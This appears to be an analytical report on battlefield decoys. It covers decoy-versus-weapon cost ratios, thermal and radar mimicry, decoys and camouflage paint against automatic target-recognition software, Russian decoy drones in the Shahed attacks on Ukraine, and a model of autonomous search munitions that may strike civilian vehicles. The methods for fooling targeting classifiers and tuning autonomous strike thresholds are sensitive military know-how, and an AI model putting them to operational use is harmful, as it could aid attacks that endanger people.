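Whether a decoy pays for itself depends partly on the price of the weapon that hits it. Metinvest says Russia fired Kh-35 missiles worth about €1 million at a mock radar that cost $1,000. Kyiv Post prices the Iskander-M missile at $3 million. The Lancet, a Russian attack drone used against artillery, probably costs less than $50,000, according to Hirado.hu's *Bedugja a fúvókát, és tíz perc alatt tank lesz belőle* (2023), which summarises a report in The Economist.

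The cheapest weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into the target through its camera. Mass production has brought its price down to $400, according to the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, quoted in an October 2026 War on the Rocks essay by the founder of Fog Defence, a decoy company.

| Decoy | Cost of decoy | Weapon drawn | Cost of weapon | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
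| Mock radar | $1,000 | Kh-35 missile | about €1 million | about 1,000 |
| Inflatable M270 | $10,000–100,000 | Iskander-M missile | $3 million | 30–300 |
| Plywood M777 | $500–600 | Lancet drone | up to $50,000 | up to 100 |
| Mock Stugna | $26 | FPV drone | $400 | 15 |
| Plywood M777 | $500–600 | FPV drone | $400 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Inflatable vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | FPV drone | $400 | 0.004–0.04 |

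The ratios assume that each decoy draws one weapon. Inflatables costing $10,000 each would pay for themselves if one in 300 drew an Iskander, but against $400 FPVs, each would have to absorb 25. The $400 price excludes the explosive and any special sensor. An FPV with a thermal camera cost about $2,500 in 2024, and at that price the plywood howitzer again costs less than the drone used against it.

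Some decoys absorb repeated hits. Mezha describes a plywood gun nicknamed Tolya that withstood 16 Lancet drones, which at up to $50,000 each could have cost as much as $800,000. But Tolya was the record holder, and the story appeared in an appeal for donations, so it doesn't show how many hits the average decoy absorbs.

Cheap drones also make it worthwhile to fire at less certain targets. Suppose a $4 million howitzer stands among three decoys. If a shot costs $3 million, hitting the howitzer yields a net gain of only $1 million, so under the threshold rule the attacker should fire only at an object whose appearance is at least nine times as likely for a real howitzer as for a decoy. If a shot costs $400, the attacker should fire unless the appearance is more than about 3,300 times as likely for a decoy, and can hit all four objects for $1,600. This ignores the pilot's time and the chance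 of losing the drone on the way, but neither is likely to offset so large a difference in cost.

Against FPVs, an expensive decoy has to justify its cost in some other way. The War on the Rocks essay considers it worthwhile if it gives troops freedom of action, for instance by keeping drones busy while they cross open ground. Modern War Institute makes a similar case for Patriot decoys, arguing that by the time the Russians recognise one, the real battery has fired or moved. Talanov told Forces News that a decoy can be useful even when a drone operator suspects that it is fake, especially if it keeps moving, because the operator needs time to decide. None of these sources quantifies the time gained, so its value is hard to judge.

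### Heat, radio and the price of likeness

A plywood gun may look real in an ordinary camera image but too cold in a thermal one. Metinvest adds metal to its mock howitzers so that, when heated, they resemble guns that have fired dozens of rounds. Inflatech uses flexible reflectors to imitate the heat of a gun that has just fired, according to Hirado.hu, and Kyiv Post reports that metallic fibres in its fabric produce a radar echo. NZ Herald reports that the first fake HIMARS were wooden frames on pick-up trucks, while the latest are metal and contain real heat and radar sources.

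Inflatech gives its mock Leopard 2 a "granularity" of 0.2 m for optical sensors, 0.6 m for thermal and 4 m for electronic, according to Fiorenza. These figures presumably describe the smallest detail the decoy reproduces for each kind of sensor. If so, a thermal camera that can pick out details smaller than 0.6 m might expose the decoy.

Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides in Ukraine towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, according to the Modern War Institute. A medium-quality decoy made of painted wood and parts from broken equipment is good enough to pass as real on such video.

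Armies often use radio signals to decide where to send a drone. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an American exercise in which soldiers placed transmitters beside inflatable guns. The opposing side picked up the signals, and a drone or a scout then wrongly confirmed that artillery was there.

The value of a second sensor follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a real gun is nine times as likely as a decoy to produce a certain video image, and also nine times as likely to produce a certain radio signal. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, observing both multiplies the odds that the gun is real by 81. If the decoy has a transmitter that copies the signal perfectly, the signal no longer helps to tell them apart, and the video alone multiplies the odds by nine.

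Copying several signals at once is expensive. The War on the Rocks essay argues that a decoy meant to use up FPV drones would need radio and heat emitters costing a fraction of $400, and finds no record of anyone using emitters that cheap. Adding emitters to an inflatable vehicle makes an already costly decoy more expensive.

Ukraine's Patriot crews have found a cheaper way to make a silent decoy look more like a real battery, which is to keep the battery's own radio and radar emissions to a minimum. The American officers contrast this with Patriot units that stay in one place and transmit regularly, which a silent decoy could not imitate.

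Crews also act out the routine of a real unit. They move the fake radar and launchers around, and after a strike they tend to the damage, which encourages the Russians to record a kill. Tending a wooden radar in this way exposes soldiers to fire. A study in a French defence journal, cited by Ukrainska Pravda, recommends having as few people as possible look after a decoy.

A large Ukrainian company built a mock HIMARS launcher that could drive. According to someone involved in the project, only the sound of the gears distinguished it from a real one. Specialists followed in another vehicle to catch people who reported its movements to the Russians.

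### Decoys and automatic target recognition

In all these cases a person probably looked at the picture before anyone fired. Some drones now carry automatic target recognition, software that classifies the objects in the camera's view. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the software's average range in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 m.

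There is little public evidence on how this software copes with decoys. CSIS states that the software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. The War on the Rocks article suggests that new decoys could fool it for a time, but its author calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He did see people react to a deception in January 2025, when he pretended over the radio to be in a trench near Pokrovsk and two Russian soldiers came out of a bunker there to check.

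Both could be right at different times. A classifier might report a new decoy as a target until the classifier's developers add pictures of it to the training data, and then reject it. CSIS says the software needs continual updates from the battlefield, and the War on the Rocks article predicts that any period of success will be short.

However, updating the software depends on damage assessment, because somebody has to recognise the decoy and label it correctly. If analysts record a strike on an inflatable launcher as a kill and use the footage for training, the classifier will learn to classify inflatables as real launchers.

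Russia appears to have designed some decoys with such software in mind. It has painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields, and Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, says in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* that they were probably meant to fool attack drones with simple image recognition. Ukrainian drones had also been attacking supply lorries on roads in occupied Ukraine, and Russia had stationed gun trucks there to shoot the drones down. In November 2026 photographs showed imitations of these trucks beside the roads, made from pick-up trucks with mock machine guns and uniformed mannequins.

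A Ukrainian Telegram channel guessed that Russian soldier mannequins are meant to fool AI drones, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that there is no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. No army appears to have published how often its classifiers mistake decoys for targets in combat.

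It is also unclear how much the software decides. Some experts believe that the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against lorries, can find and strike targets by itself. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. The Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it. A decoy that fools the software would still have to fool the operator, but an operator who supervises several drones has less time to check each target.

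### Striped trucks

In mid-2026 some Russian lorries appeared painted in zebra stripes. The stripes are meant to make the classifier miss the lorry, which would lower the classifier's true-positive rate and therefore its per-input accuracy. Unlike decoys, they do not change the number of real or fake targets, so they do not affect prevalence.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a lorry look unlike the images the classifier learned from. Russia had also put tyres on the wings of some of its aircraft. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have similar difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

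Decoys and paint can reduce precision by the same amount. In the example below, 100 military lorries share a road with 900 other vehicles, and the classifier flags 90% of the lorries and 10% of the other vehicles. The enemy either adds 900 decoys, of which the classifier also flags 10%, or paints the lorries so that the classifier flags only half as many of them as before.

| | Prevalence | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | Lorries missed |
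|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| 900 decoys added | 5% | 90 | 180 | 33% | 10 |
| Lorries painted | 10% | 45 | 90 | 33% | 55 |

Paint is much easier to test for. A few pictures of striped lorries would show that the classifier misses them, and training it on thousands more could restore its true-positive rate. Humphreys expects the Russians to change the pattern when that happens, and one lorry has already appeared with black and white swirls. Testing the classifier on pictures of painted lorries would not reveal the extra decoys, and its makers would have to halve the false-positive rate to restore precision to 50%.

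Zebra stripes painted on military lorries may do little while people still choose the targets. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which expects a small psychological effect at most, since an operator with a thermal camera might not even see the stripes. They are obvious on an ordinary camera, and could help the operator tell a military lorry from civilian ones on the same road.

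## Unarmed drones in Russia's attacks on Ukraine's air defence, 2024–2026

Since 2024, Russia has flown cheap, mostly unarmed decoy drones among the armed ones it launches at Ukrainian cities, power stations and railways. Ukraine's air defence has to decide which drones to shoot at, and if it ignores an armed one, people may die.

Most of the armed drones are Shahed-136s, which Iran designed to fly to a set of coordinates and explode there. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII*, a bulletin based on Ukrainian Air Force reports, counts about 11,000 drone attacks in 2024 and 54,700 in 2025. Both totals include decoys.

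### The Gerbera and the Parodiya

The Gerbera is a light drone of foam and plywood with a triangular wing like the Shahed's. The Parodiya is simpler. Re: Russia's *Missile-Financial Balance* (2025) puts the cost of a decoy at up to $10,000 and that of a basic Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000.

Foam reflects little radar energy, so a bare decoy would look fainter than a Shahed. A reflector called a Luneburg lens corrects this. It is a ball of layered plastic with a metal cap on one side. The layers bend incoming radar waves so that they meet at the cap, which sends them back towards the radar. An ideal lens returns as strong an echo as a flat metal plate of the same cross-section facing the radar squarely:

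echo area = 4π × (cross-section of the lens)² / (radar wavelength)²

At a wavelength of 3 cm, a radar-reflecting lens 10 cm across has an echo area of about 0.9 square metres, the same as a metal ball about a metre wide. At a wavelength of 10 cm, the echo is 11 times weaker, so a defender who compared radar readings at these two wavelengths could in principle notice the lens. A pilot watching through an interceptor drone's camera can see the decoy itself, but only after the interceptor has been launched.

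Speed doesn't always show which drones are armed either. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, said in September 2026 that Russia combines decoys, ordinary Shaheds and newer jet-powered ones in the same attack, and that the jets sometimes fly at only about 170 km/h. At that speed, a jet is easier to shoot down but harder to identify as armed.

### Estimates of the decoy share

On 8 September 2025, Ukrainian officials began publishing the approximate number of armed Shaheds in each attack. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) adds up these numbers by month and treats the remaining drones as decoys. Welsch's monitor, which the Konrad Adenauer Foundation publishes with the Kyiv Dialogue, gives its own shares of armed drones and decoys.

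Welsch and Anokhin both start from 5,131 launches for December. Welsch puts the decoys at 38%, or about 1,950. Anokhin counts 3,065 armed drones, which leaves 2,066 others, or 40%. Neither explains the difference of about 116 drones. The official counts of armed drones are rough (300, 270, 400 and 300 for the month's four largest attacks), and the two analysts may have handled unclear reports differently. Their estimates are close, but this only weakly confirms them, because both analysts rely on the same authorities to tell armed drones from unarmed ones.

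| Month | Drones launched | Decoys, Welsch's monitor | Decoys, from counts of armed drones | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6,297 | around half | 41%, projected | 89% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | about 40% | 42% | 80% |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 38% | 38% | 84% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38% | 40% | 81% |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | 37% | no figure | 90% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 35% | 34% | 89% |

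The April figure of 34% comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, which counted 4,335 armed drones. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation describes the other 63% in March as "Shahed or Gerbera drones", where "Gerbera" is presumably a mistake for "Geran".

The July figures are too weak to show that the unarmed share fell from half in July 2025 to 40% by the autumn, as the table may suggest. Anokhin's estimates for January to August 2025 all put armed drones at 59% of launches, so they appear to apply a later average to earlier months. Re: Russia also gives a figure of half, but cites a Forbes Ukraine report on what Russian factories were making, and output can differ from launches if Russia stores one kind of drone and uses up the other.

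Even the later shares depend on how well the Air Force identifies drones. Wreckage is good evidence, but it isn't always found. Radar can track drones that nobody recovers, though the decoys' reflectors are meant to mislead it. If controllers misclassified one in ten Shaheds and three in ten decoys, a true decoy share of 40% would appear as 34%. That six-point error would be as large as the fall between December and April.

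The share of decoys also varies widely between attacks, which the monthly average doesn't show. On 5–6 December only 300 of 653 drones were armed, so 54% were decoys. On 22–23 December 37% were decoys. Anokhin notes that armed drones can make up 80% of a small attack. Crews defending one city may face a different mix from the attack as a whole, depending on the routes Russia chooses.

April 2026 is the latest month with a published decoy share. Inshe TV's *Україна збиває до 85% російських реактивних дронів* (2026) quotes Ihnat saying that the Air Force now reports ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas together and jet drones separately. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counts 6,421 drones in November 2026, including 2,809 jets, and describes the number of decoys as unknown but probably low. Decoys made up at most 56% of the total, even if every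 drone without a jet engine was a decoy. If the ratio of decoys to ordinary Shaheds was the same as in April, the decoy share was about 19%.

### The cost of one night

Suppose Russia launches 300 armed drones and 200 decoys in a night, so the prevalence of armed drones is 60%. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* counts four attacks of more than 500 drones in April 2026, so this would be an ordinary large attack. Suppose also that Ukraine cannot tell armed drones from decoys, fires once at each and always hits.

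The missile prices below come from Re: Russia, and the $2,500 price for an interceptor drone is an assumption. The last column gives the cost-exchange ratio for a $10,000 decoy.

| Weapon | Price per shot | Spent on 300 armed drones | Spent on 200 decoys | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-9X missile | about $1 million | $300 million | $200 million | 100 |
| IRIS-T SL missile | $485,000 | $146 million | $97 million | 49 |
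| Interceptor drone | $2,500 | $750,000 | $500,000 | 0.25 |

The 200 decoys cost Russia up to $2 million. Ukraine would spend far more than that if it shot them down with missiles, but less if it used interceptor drones, unless it needed more than four for each decoy.

Ukraine also relies on jamming and on mobile teams with heavy machine guns, so it wouldn't fire missiles at every drone in a night's attack. But if it fires one IRIS-T missile at each of just five decoys out of 200, it spends $2.4 million, more than all 200 cost to build.

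Missiles are also scarce. Re: Russia reports that the manufacturer was making 500 to 600 IRIS-T SL missiles a year in 2025, so firing one at each of 200 decoys could use up about a third of a year's output in one night. Re: Russia also reports that Ukraine ran short of laser-guided rockets for shooting down drones and increasingly had to send helicopters and fighter jets, which cost far more to operate. Interceptor drones are easier to replace. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, mentions an order for 8,000 Octopus-100 interceptors, and 200 decoys would use up 2.5% of them.

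The price of a shot also determines whether it is worth trying to tell decoys from Shaheds. With the example detector from earlier, which reports 90% of real targets and 10% of decoys, Ukraine would fire at 270 of the 300 armed drones and 20 of the 200 decoys. That would save 210 shots compared with firing at every drone, but let 30 armed drones through.

With IRIS-T missiles, sorting saves $102 million, or $3.4 million for each armed drone let through. It is then worthwhile if a Shahed does less than $3.4 million of damage on average. With interceptor drones, sorting saves only $525,000, or $17,500 for each armed drone let through. A Shahed costs more than $17,500 to build, and does far more damage than that if it hits a transformer or a block of flats. A defender with plenty of cheap interceptors should therefore shoot at everything, as NATO's pilots did over Kosovo when they had bombs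 to spare.

### Decoys in the interception rate

Decoys make it hard to tell from the published interception rate how many armed drones got through. Welsch gives a rate of 81% for December 2025, when Ukraine did not intercept 987 of the 5,131 drones. The share of the 3,065 armed drones that got through could be anywhere from zero, if all 987 were decoys, to 32%, if all 987 were armed.

Welsch's count of hits narrows the range. He reports that about 920 of the 1,052 drones and missiles Ukraine did not intercept struck a target. At most 65 of those hits were missiles, so at least 855 were drones. If only armed drones count as hits, Ukraine stopped between 68% and 72% of them, about ten percentage points below the headline rate.

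An attacker can raise the defender's reported interception rate by adding decoys. If Ukraine stops 210 of 300 armed drones, the rate is 70%. If Russia adds 200 decoys and all of them come down without doing harm, the report may show 410 interceptions out of 500, or 82%, even though 90 armed drones still get through.

Some of those interceptions may not have required a shot. In Anokhin's monthly table, hits and interceptions add up exactly to the number of launches, so a decoy that ran out of fuel over a field must be counted as one or the other. If it is counted as an interception, it raises the interception rate even though no one fired. Ukrainian totals also include drones that jamming sent off course.

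Differences in the share of decoys can distort comparisons of hit rates between nights. By Anokhin's figures, 20% of armed drones hit something on 5–6 December and 12% did on 13–14 December. The rates for all drones, including decoys, were closer, at about 9% and 7%, because decoys made up more of the first attack.

Among drones that were not intercepted, the share that missed their targets rose from 2% in autumn 2025 to 17% in April 2026 and 25% in May. Welsch attributes the rise to worse Russian aim, but it could partly reflect more decoys getting through or a change in how the Air Force counts them, since a decoy that crashes in a field also looks like a miss.

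### Whether decoys exhaust the defence

Anokhin says the main purpose of decoys is to distract and exhaust air defence. He considers the constant use of many drones the most important reason more of them hit their targets in 2025. In July 2025, Re: Russia wrote that the problem drone and missile attacks posed for Ukraine appeared unsolvable.

However, Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80% in October 2025 to 91.5% in May 2026, even though monthly launches rose by 42%, from 5,298 to 7,503. The number of drones not intercepted fell from 1,077 to 634. Welsch attributes this to better coordination and new interceptor drones. The rate was 92% during a large attack on 2 June, and he concludes that launching drones en masse had so far worked no better for Russia than smaller attacks.

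These figures are good evidence that sheer numbers did not exhaust Ukraine's air defence, at least at the scale Russia had reached. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of decoys, because the number of decoys barely changed. Subtracting the armed drones from all launches leaves 2,235 decoys in October and 2,248 in April, while armed drones rose from 3,063 to 4,335.

Welsch counts 979 hits in October and 595 in April. Hits fell from about 32% to 14% of the armed drones launched. Decoys also made up a smaller share of launches, so the improvement in air defence did not come from decoys inflating its success rate.

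Interception rates before October don't suggest that decoys were the main problem either. Re: Russia reports steady rates of 94–97% from August 2024 to February 2025, when Russia introduced the decoys, though the decoys may have helped keep the rate high. Between July and October 2025 the rate dropped from 89% to 80%, even though Russia launched fewer drones and, by every estimate in the table, fewer decoys. Anokhin lists other causes, including antennas that resist jamming, cameras that let operators steer around defences, and targets closer to the front. All of these make an armed drone harder to stop, with or without decoys.

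He also finds that the largest attacks usually have the lowest hit rates. In some large attacks deep into Ukraine, 8% of the armed drones hit something, compared with 70–80% in some attacks of 100 to 200 drones. But large attacks are often on well-defended cities, while small ones often involve a short flight to a target near the border, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attack size.

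To separate the two effects, suppose the defence can engage 400 drones in a night and chooses targets at random when more arrive.

| Attack | Armed drones | Decoys | Armed drones engaged | Armed drones not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones only | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 200 decoys added | 300 | 200 | 240 | 60 |
| 200 armed drones added instead | 500 | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| 200 decoys added, half of them recognised | 300 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

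With the 200 decoys, 60 armed drones get through, whereas 100 would get through if Russia added 200 armed drones instead. If the defence could engage 500 drones, none would get through in either case, and the decoys would only use up Ukraine's ammunition and effort. Decoys therefore matter most when the defence is near its limit, which Ukraine has raised by building interceptors.

Time limits the defence as well as money. Welsch explains that interceptor drones are only slightly faster than their targets, so crews have to predict the flight path, and a small error means a miss. During heavy attacks over the Black Sea, as many as 50 drones may arrive within 30 seconds. A crew chasing a decoy then can't go after the Shahed behind it, even if its interceptor was inexpensive.

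Ukraine could therefore have a high interception rate and still heavily drain its crews and stocks. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, reports that interceptor sorties rose by almost 55% between February and March. Some of those flights must have gone after decoys, but the summary doesn't give a number. Heavier attacks may also explain part of the rise, since the Konrad Adenauer Foundation counts more drones and missiles in March than in any earlier month of the war. The drain can't be measured unless Ukraine publishes how many interceptors it used for each armed drone it stopped.

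Decoys also use up some of Russia's launch capacity. Re: Russia's *A War of Attrition in The Skies* reports that Russia needed almost a full day to launch the 948 drones of its attack on 23–24 March, partly because it has few launch sites. When launchers limit the size of an attack, each decoy takes the place of an armed drone, so the best mix depends on launch capacity as well as the price of each.

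Anokhin argues that drones in combined attacks serve mainly to wear down the defence so that missiles can get through. The effect isn't clear from the missile figures. Ukraine intercepted 37% of ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in April and 26% in May. The number of decoys changed little between March and April, and Welsch thinks the April drop was probably linked to a shortage of Patriot interceptors after heavy use in the war with Iran.

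### Jets instead of decoys

Russia also lowered the interception rate by using more jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to the summary of Texty's analysis, and about 2,800 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. 24 Kanal, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reported in August that Russia had moved from mass launches to attacks of about 150 to 300 drones, with more jets among them. Russia would have had less reason to change tactics if flooding had been working well.

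In October 2026, Ukraine shot down 4,859 of 6,473 drones (75%), according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). It stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered ones. The report lists only Shahed types, so its total may exclude decoys. Excluding them could by itself make October's interception rate look worse than May's, which included decoys.

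By late November the defence had partly caught up. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Ukraine destroyed 77.4% of 1,126 jet drones and stopped 91% of all other drones on 22–28 November. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jet drones got through, compared with about 70 of the others.

The 91% rate covers ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas together. If a third of that group were decoys and none of them counted as getting through, the rate for ordinary Shaheds would be about 86%. The overall rate of 83% also depends on the mix of drones. If Russia had replaced 400 of the jets with ordinary Shaheds and decoys, and Ukraine had stopped each group at the same rate as before, it would have risen to about 86%.

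### When a Gerbera is not harmless

In the example with room for 400 engagements, Ukraine could engage every armed drone once it recognised half the decoys. This works only if Ukraine can safely ignore the decoys it recognises. Anokhin notes that some decoys carry small shaped charges and that Russia also uses decoys for video reconnaissance. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces use Gerberas with cameras and radio control to chase moving targets behind the front.

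A controller may then identify every Gerbera correctly and still not know whether it is dangerous. Leaving one alone is cheaper on average only if

share of Gerberas that are armed × damage each would do < cost of shooting one down

If 5% of Gerberas carry a charge that would do $100,000 of damage, the expected loss from ignoring one is $5,000. That justifies using a $2,500 interceptor drone but not a $485,000 missile, which would be worthwhile only if the charge could do $9.7 million of damage. A defender with plenty of interceptor drones therefore gains nothing from recognising a Gerbera, because it is worth shooting down anyway, while a defender with only missiles should usually still hold fire.

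Russia would need to arm very few Gerberas to draw fire to the rest. Suppose Ukraine has learned to recognise all 200 Gerberas in an attack and leaves them alone. If Russia puts small warheads in ten of them and Ukraine goes back to shooting at all 200, Ukraine will be firing at 190 unarmed drones.

By this report's definitions, the ten armed Gerberas are real targets, so prevalence rises from 60% to 62%. The precision of a defender who shoots at everything rises by the same amount, but the defender is worse off. The monthly statistics may not show the change, because the official figure for strike drones covers Shaheds and Gerans, and an armed Gerbera would still be counted as a decoy. If one in ten of December's 2,066 decoys carried a charge, 36% of that month's launches were unarmed, rather than 40%.

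An unarmed Gerbera with a camera can show Russia where the defenders are or what an earlier drone hit, so it may still be worth shooting down. However, firing at it may also reveal the air-defence crew's position to the camera. If a Gerbera carried a smaller attack drone, the defenders would have to stop it before it released that drone, which would leave them less time to identify it.

Wreckage can help Ukraine estimate how many Gerberas carried charges or cameras in past attacks, but Russia can equip more of the drones this way before the next attack.

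## A search munition with one warhead among false targets

Ukraine's air defence fires many times in a night, so a shot wasted on a Gerbera decoy uses up one interceptor and some time. The same mistake is much more serious for a weapon that destroys itself in its first attack, because it can no longer search for the real target.

A wide area search munition is an expendable aircraft with a warhead. It flies over an area, examines objects with its own sensor and dives into the first one it classifies as a target, without human approval. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) modelled this kind of weapon at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*. The US military was developing several types at the time.

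The model's "false targets" include both decoys and clutter. In a 2005 dissertation on the same problem, *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, Kish counts non-combatants, decoys and objects of little strategic value as false targets.

The paper uses "probability of a false target report" for the chance that the sensor correctly rejects a false target, so a value of 98% means a false-positive rate of 2%. Below, P is the true-positive rate, F is the false-positive rate and N is the number of false targets expected in the area.

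### How one mistake ends the search

The munition sweeps a rectangular area once at constant speed. The area contains one stationary real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and false targets scattered at random.

Suppose the real target lies halfway through the sweep. On average the munition passes N/2 false targets first, and it would report FN/2 of them as real. For randomly scattered objects, the chance of no false report at all is e^(−FN/2), where e is about 2.718. Only then does the munition get as far as the real target, which it attacks with probability P. Averaging over all the places the target could be gives

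chance of attacking the real target = P × (1 − e^(−FN)) / (FN)

The part after P is the chance that the munition is still flying when it reaches the target. It depends on FN, the average number of false reports the munition would make over the whole area if it never attacked. The chance is 95% when FN is 0.1, 63% when FN is 1, and 20% when FN is 5.

The munition attacks nothing if it misses the real target and rejects every false one:

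chance of no attack = (1 − P) × e^(−FN)

In all other cases it attacks a false target.

Extra decoys therefore lower the munition's chance of attacking the real target even though P stays the same. They cannot have this effect on a sensor that only sends reports. Doubling N again has the same effect as doubling F, since the two appear only as a product.

### Doubling the number of false targets

To find the best threshold, Kish and colleagues describe the sensor's ROC curve by a formula with a single parameter, c:

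F = P / (c − (c − 1)P)

The odds of reporting a real target are c times the odds of reporting a false one. A sensor that guesses at random has a c of 1, and a better sensor has a higher c. The example detector from earlier, with rates of 90% and 10%, has a c of 81. Kish and colleagues set c to 100, so their sensor is slightly better.

The first two rows of the table give the results of their example, which has 25 false targets. The other three rows give results from the same formulas with 50 false targets.

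| False targets expected | Threshold | P | F | Attacks real target | Attacks false target | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | best | 72.3% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 31.8% | 14.7% |
| 25 | false attacks capped at 20% | 56.3% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 20% | 31.7% |
| 50 | unchanged from first row | 72.3% | 2.5% | 41% | 51% | 8% |
| 50 | best | 64% | 1.7% | 43% | 42% | 15% |
| 50 | false attacks capped at 20% | 36% | 0.6% | 31% | 20% | 49% |

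"Best" here means the threshold that gives the highest chance of attacking the real target, with no penalty for attacking a false one. With 25 false targets, nearly a third of munitions attack a false one even at this threshold. The cap lowers the chance of attacking the real target by five percentage points and the chance of attacking a false one by 12.

The cap counts all false attacks equally, whether the munition hits a wreck or a school bus. If five of the 25 false targets are civilian vehicles and the sensor mistakes them for the target as often as it does the others, about 6% of munitions would hit a civilian vehicle at the best threshold, and 4% under the cap.

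When the number of false targets doubles and the threshold stays the same, the chance of attacking the real target falls from 53.5% to about 41%. Adjusting the threshold recovers less than two of the 12.6 points lost, because its two effects almost cancel out. A stricter threshold raises the munition's chance of reaching the target from 57% to 67% but lowers its chance of recognising the target on arrival from 72% to 64%.

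Re-setting the threshold helps just as little with the bell curves used for the example detector. The best chance of attacking the real target is about 55% with 25 false targets. With 50, it falls to 45% if the threshold stays the same, or 47% if the threshold is re-set.

Re-setting the threshold does reduce false attacks, from 51% to 42% in the table, so it is worth more when a false attack does harm beyond the loss of the munition. The earlier score accounts for that harm by adding one for each real target attacked and subtracting one for each fake. With 25 false targets, the best threshold for this score happens to be close to the one that meets the 20% cap, and 100 munitions score about 28. With 50 false targets, they score about 6 at the same threshold and about 11 at the best one, so even by this measure re-setting recovers less than a quarter of the loss.

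A better sensor would help much more. With 50 false targets and P still at 72.3%, F must fall by half, to about 1.3%, to restore the 53.5% chance. That requires a c of about 200, twice the original figure.

False targets also reduce the munition's effectiveness less when the area holds several real targets. In another of Kish and colleagues' examples, with an average of five real targets and 50 false ones, the munition attacks a real target 79.3% of the time and a false one 16.1%. The best P is 51.3%, lower than with a single real target, because a munition that misses one real target can still find another.

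Extra warheads may add little when a commander limits false attacks. With unlimited warheads and 25 false targets, a munition set to a P of 72.3% would attack the real target 72.3% of the time and at least one false target 47% of the time. Capping the chance of any false attack at 20% lowers the chance of attacking the real target to about 47%, slightly less than the 48.3% achieved with one warhead. A munition that still has warheads after hitting the real target can go on to attack false ones.

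In a hypothetical example in Kish's dissertation, a commander wants more than a 50% chance of attacking the target and less than a 30% chance of attacking any false target. The commander cannot have both, whether the aircraft carries one warhead or five, and carrying more than five makes almost no difference.

### Changing the threshold during the flight

A munition does slightly better with a threshold that starts strict and becomes more lenient during the flight than with a single fixed one. A mistaken attack early in the sweep gives up the chance to search the rest of the area, but in the last few seconds there is almost nothing left to search. Kish and colleagues call the final stage "go for broke", because a munition about to run out of area to search may as well attack anything that could be the target.

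In the example with 25 false targets, the equations give a best P of about 64% at the start, 72% halfway through, and 100% just before the end, when the munition attacks whatever it sees.

Varying the threshold helps only a little. Kish and colleagues found it at most 3.4% better than the best constant threshold, raising the chance of attacking the real target from 53.5% to about 55%. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a thesis at the same institute, adds that without a cap, the varying threshold also leads to more false attacks. With a tight cap, the best schedule becomes almost flat, so varying the threshold gains little.

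The gain is small because every part of the area is equally likely to hold the target and has the same density of false targets. Kish and colleagues also consider a target whose rough position is known. Its position follows a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of half a unit of distance. The munition starts at the most likely point and spirals outwards to search a disc with a radius of five units, or ten standard deviations. At the example's density, the disc holds about 390 false targets.

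With no cap on false attacks, the best constant threshold gives a 61.5% chance of attacking the real target and a 38.5% chance of attacking a false one. A 20% cap cuts the chance of attacking the real target to 5.7%, because a munition that has to search the whole disc can meet the cap only by ignoring nearly everything. A varying threshold does far better because the munition can switch off its sensor once it is so far out that the target is unlikely to be there.

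Most of this improvement comes from choosing when to stop the search. If the munition kept a constant P of 70% but stopped after one unit of distance, it would still cover the target's position 86% of the time and would face only about 16 false targets. By the same formulas, it would attack the real target about 54% of the time and a false one 19% of the time, which is within the cap.

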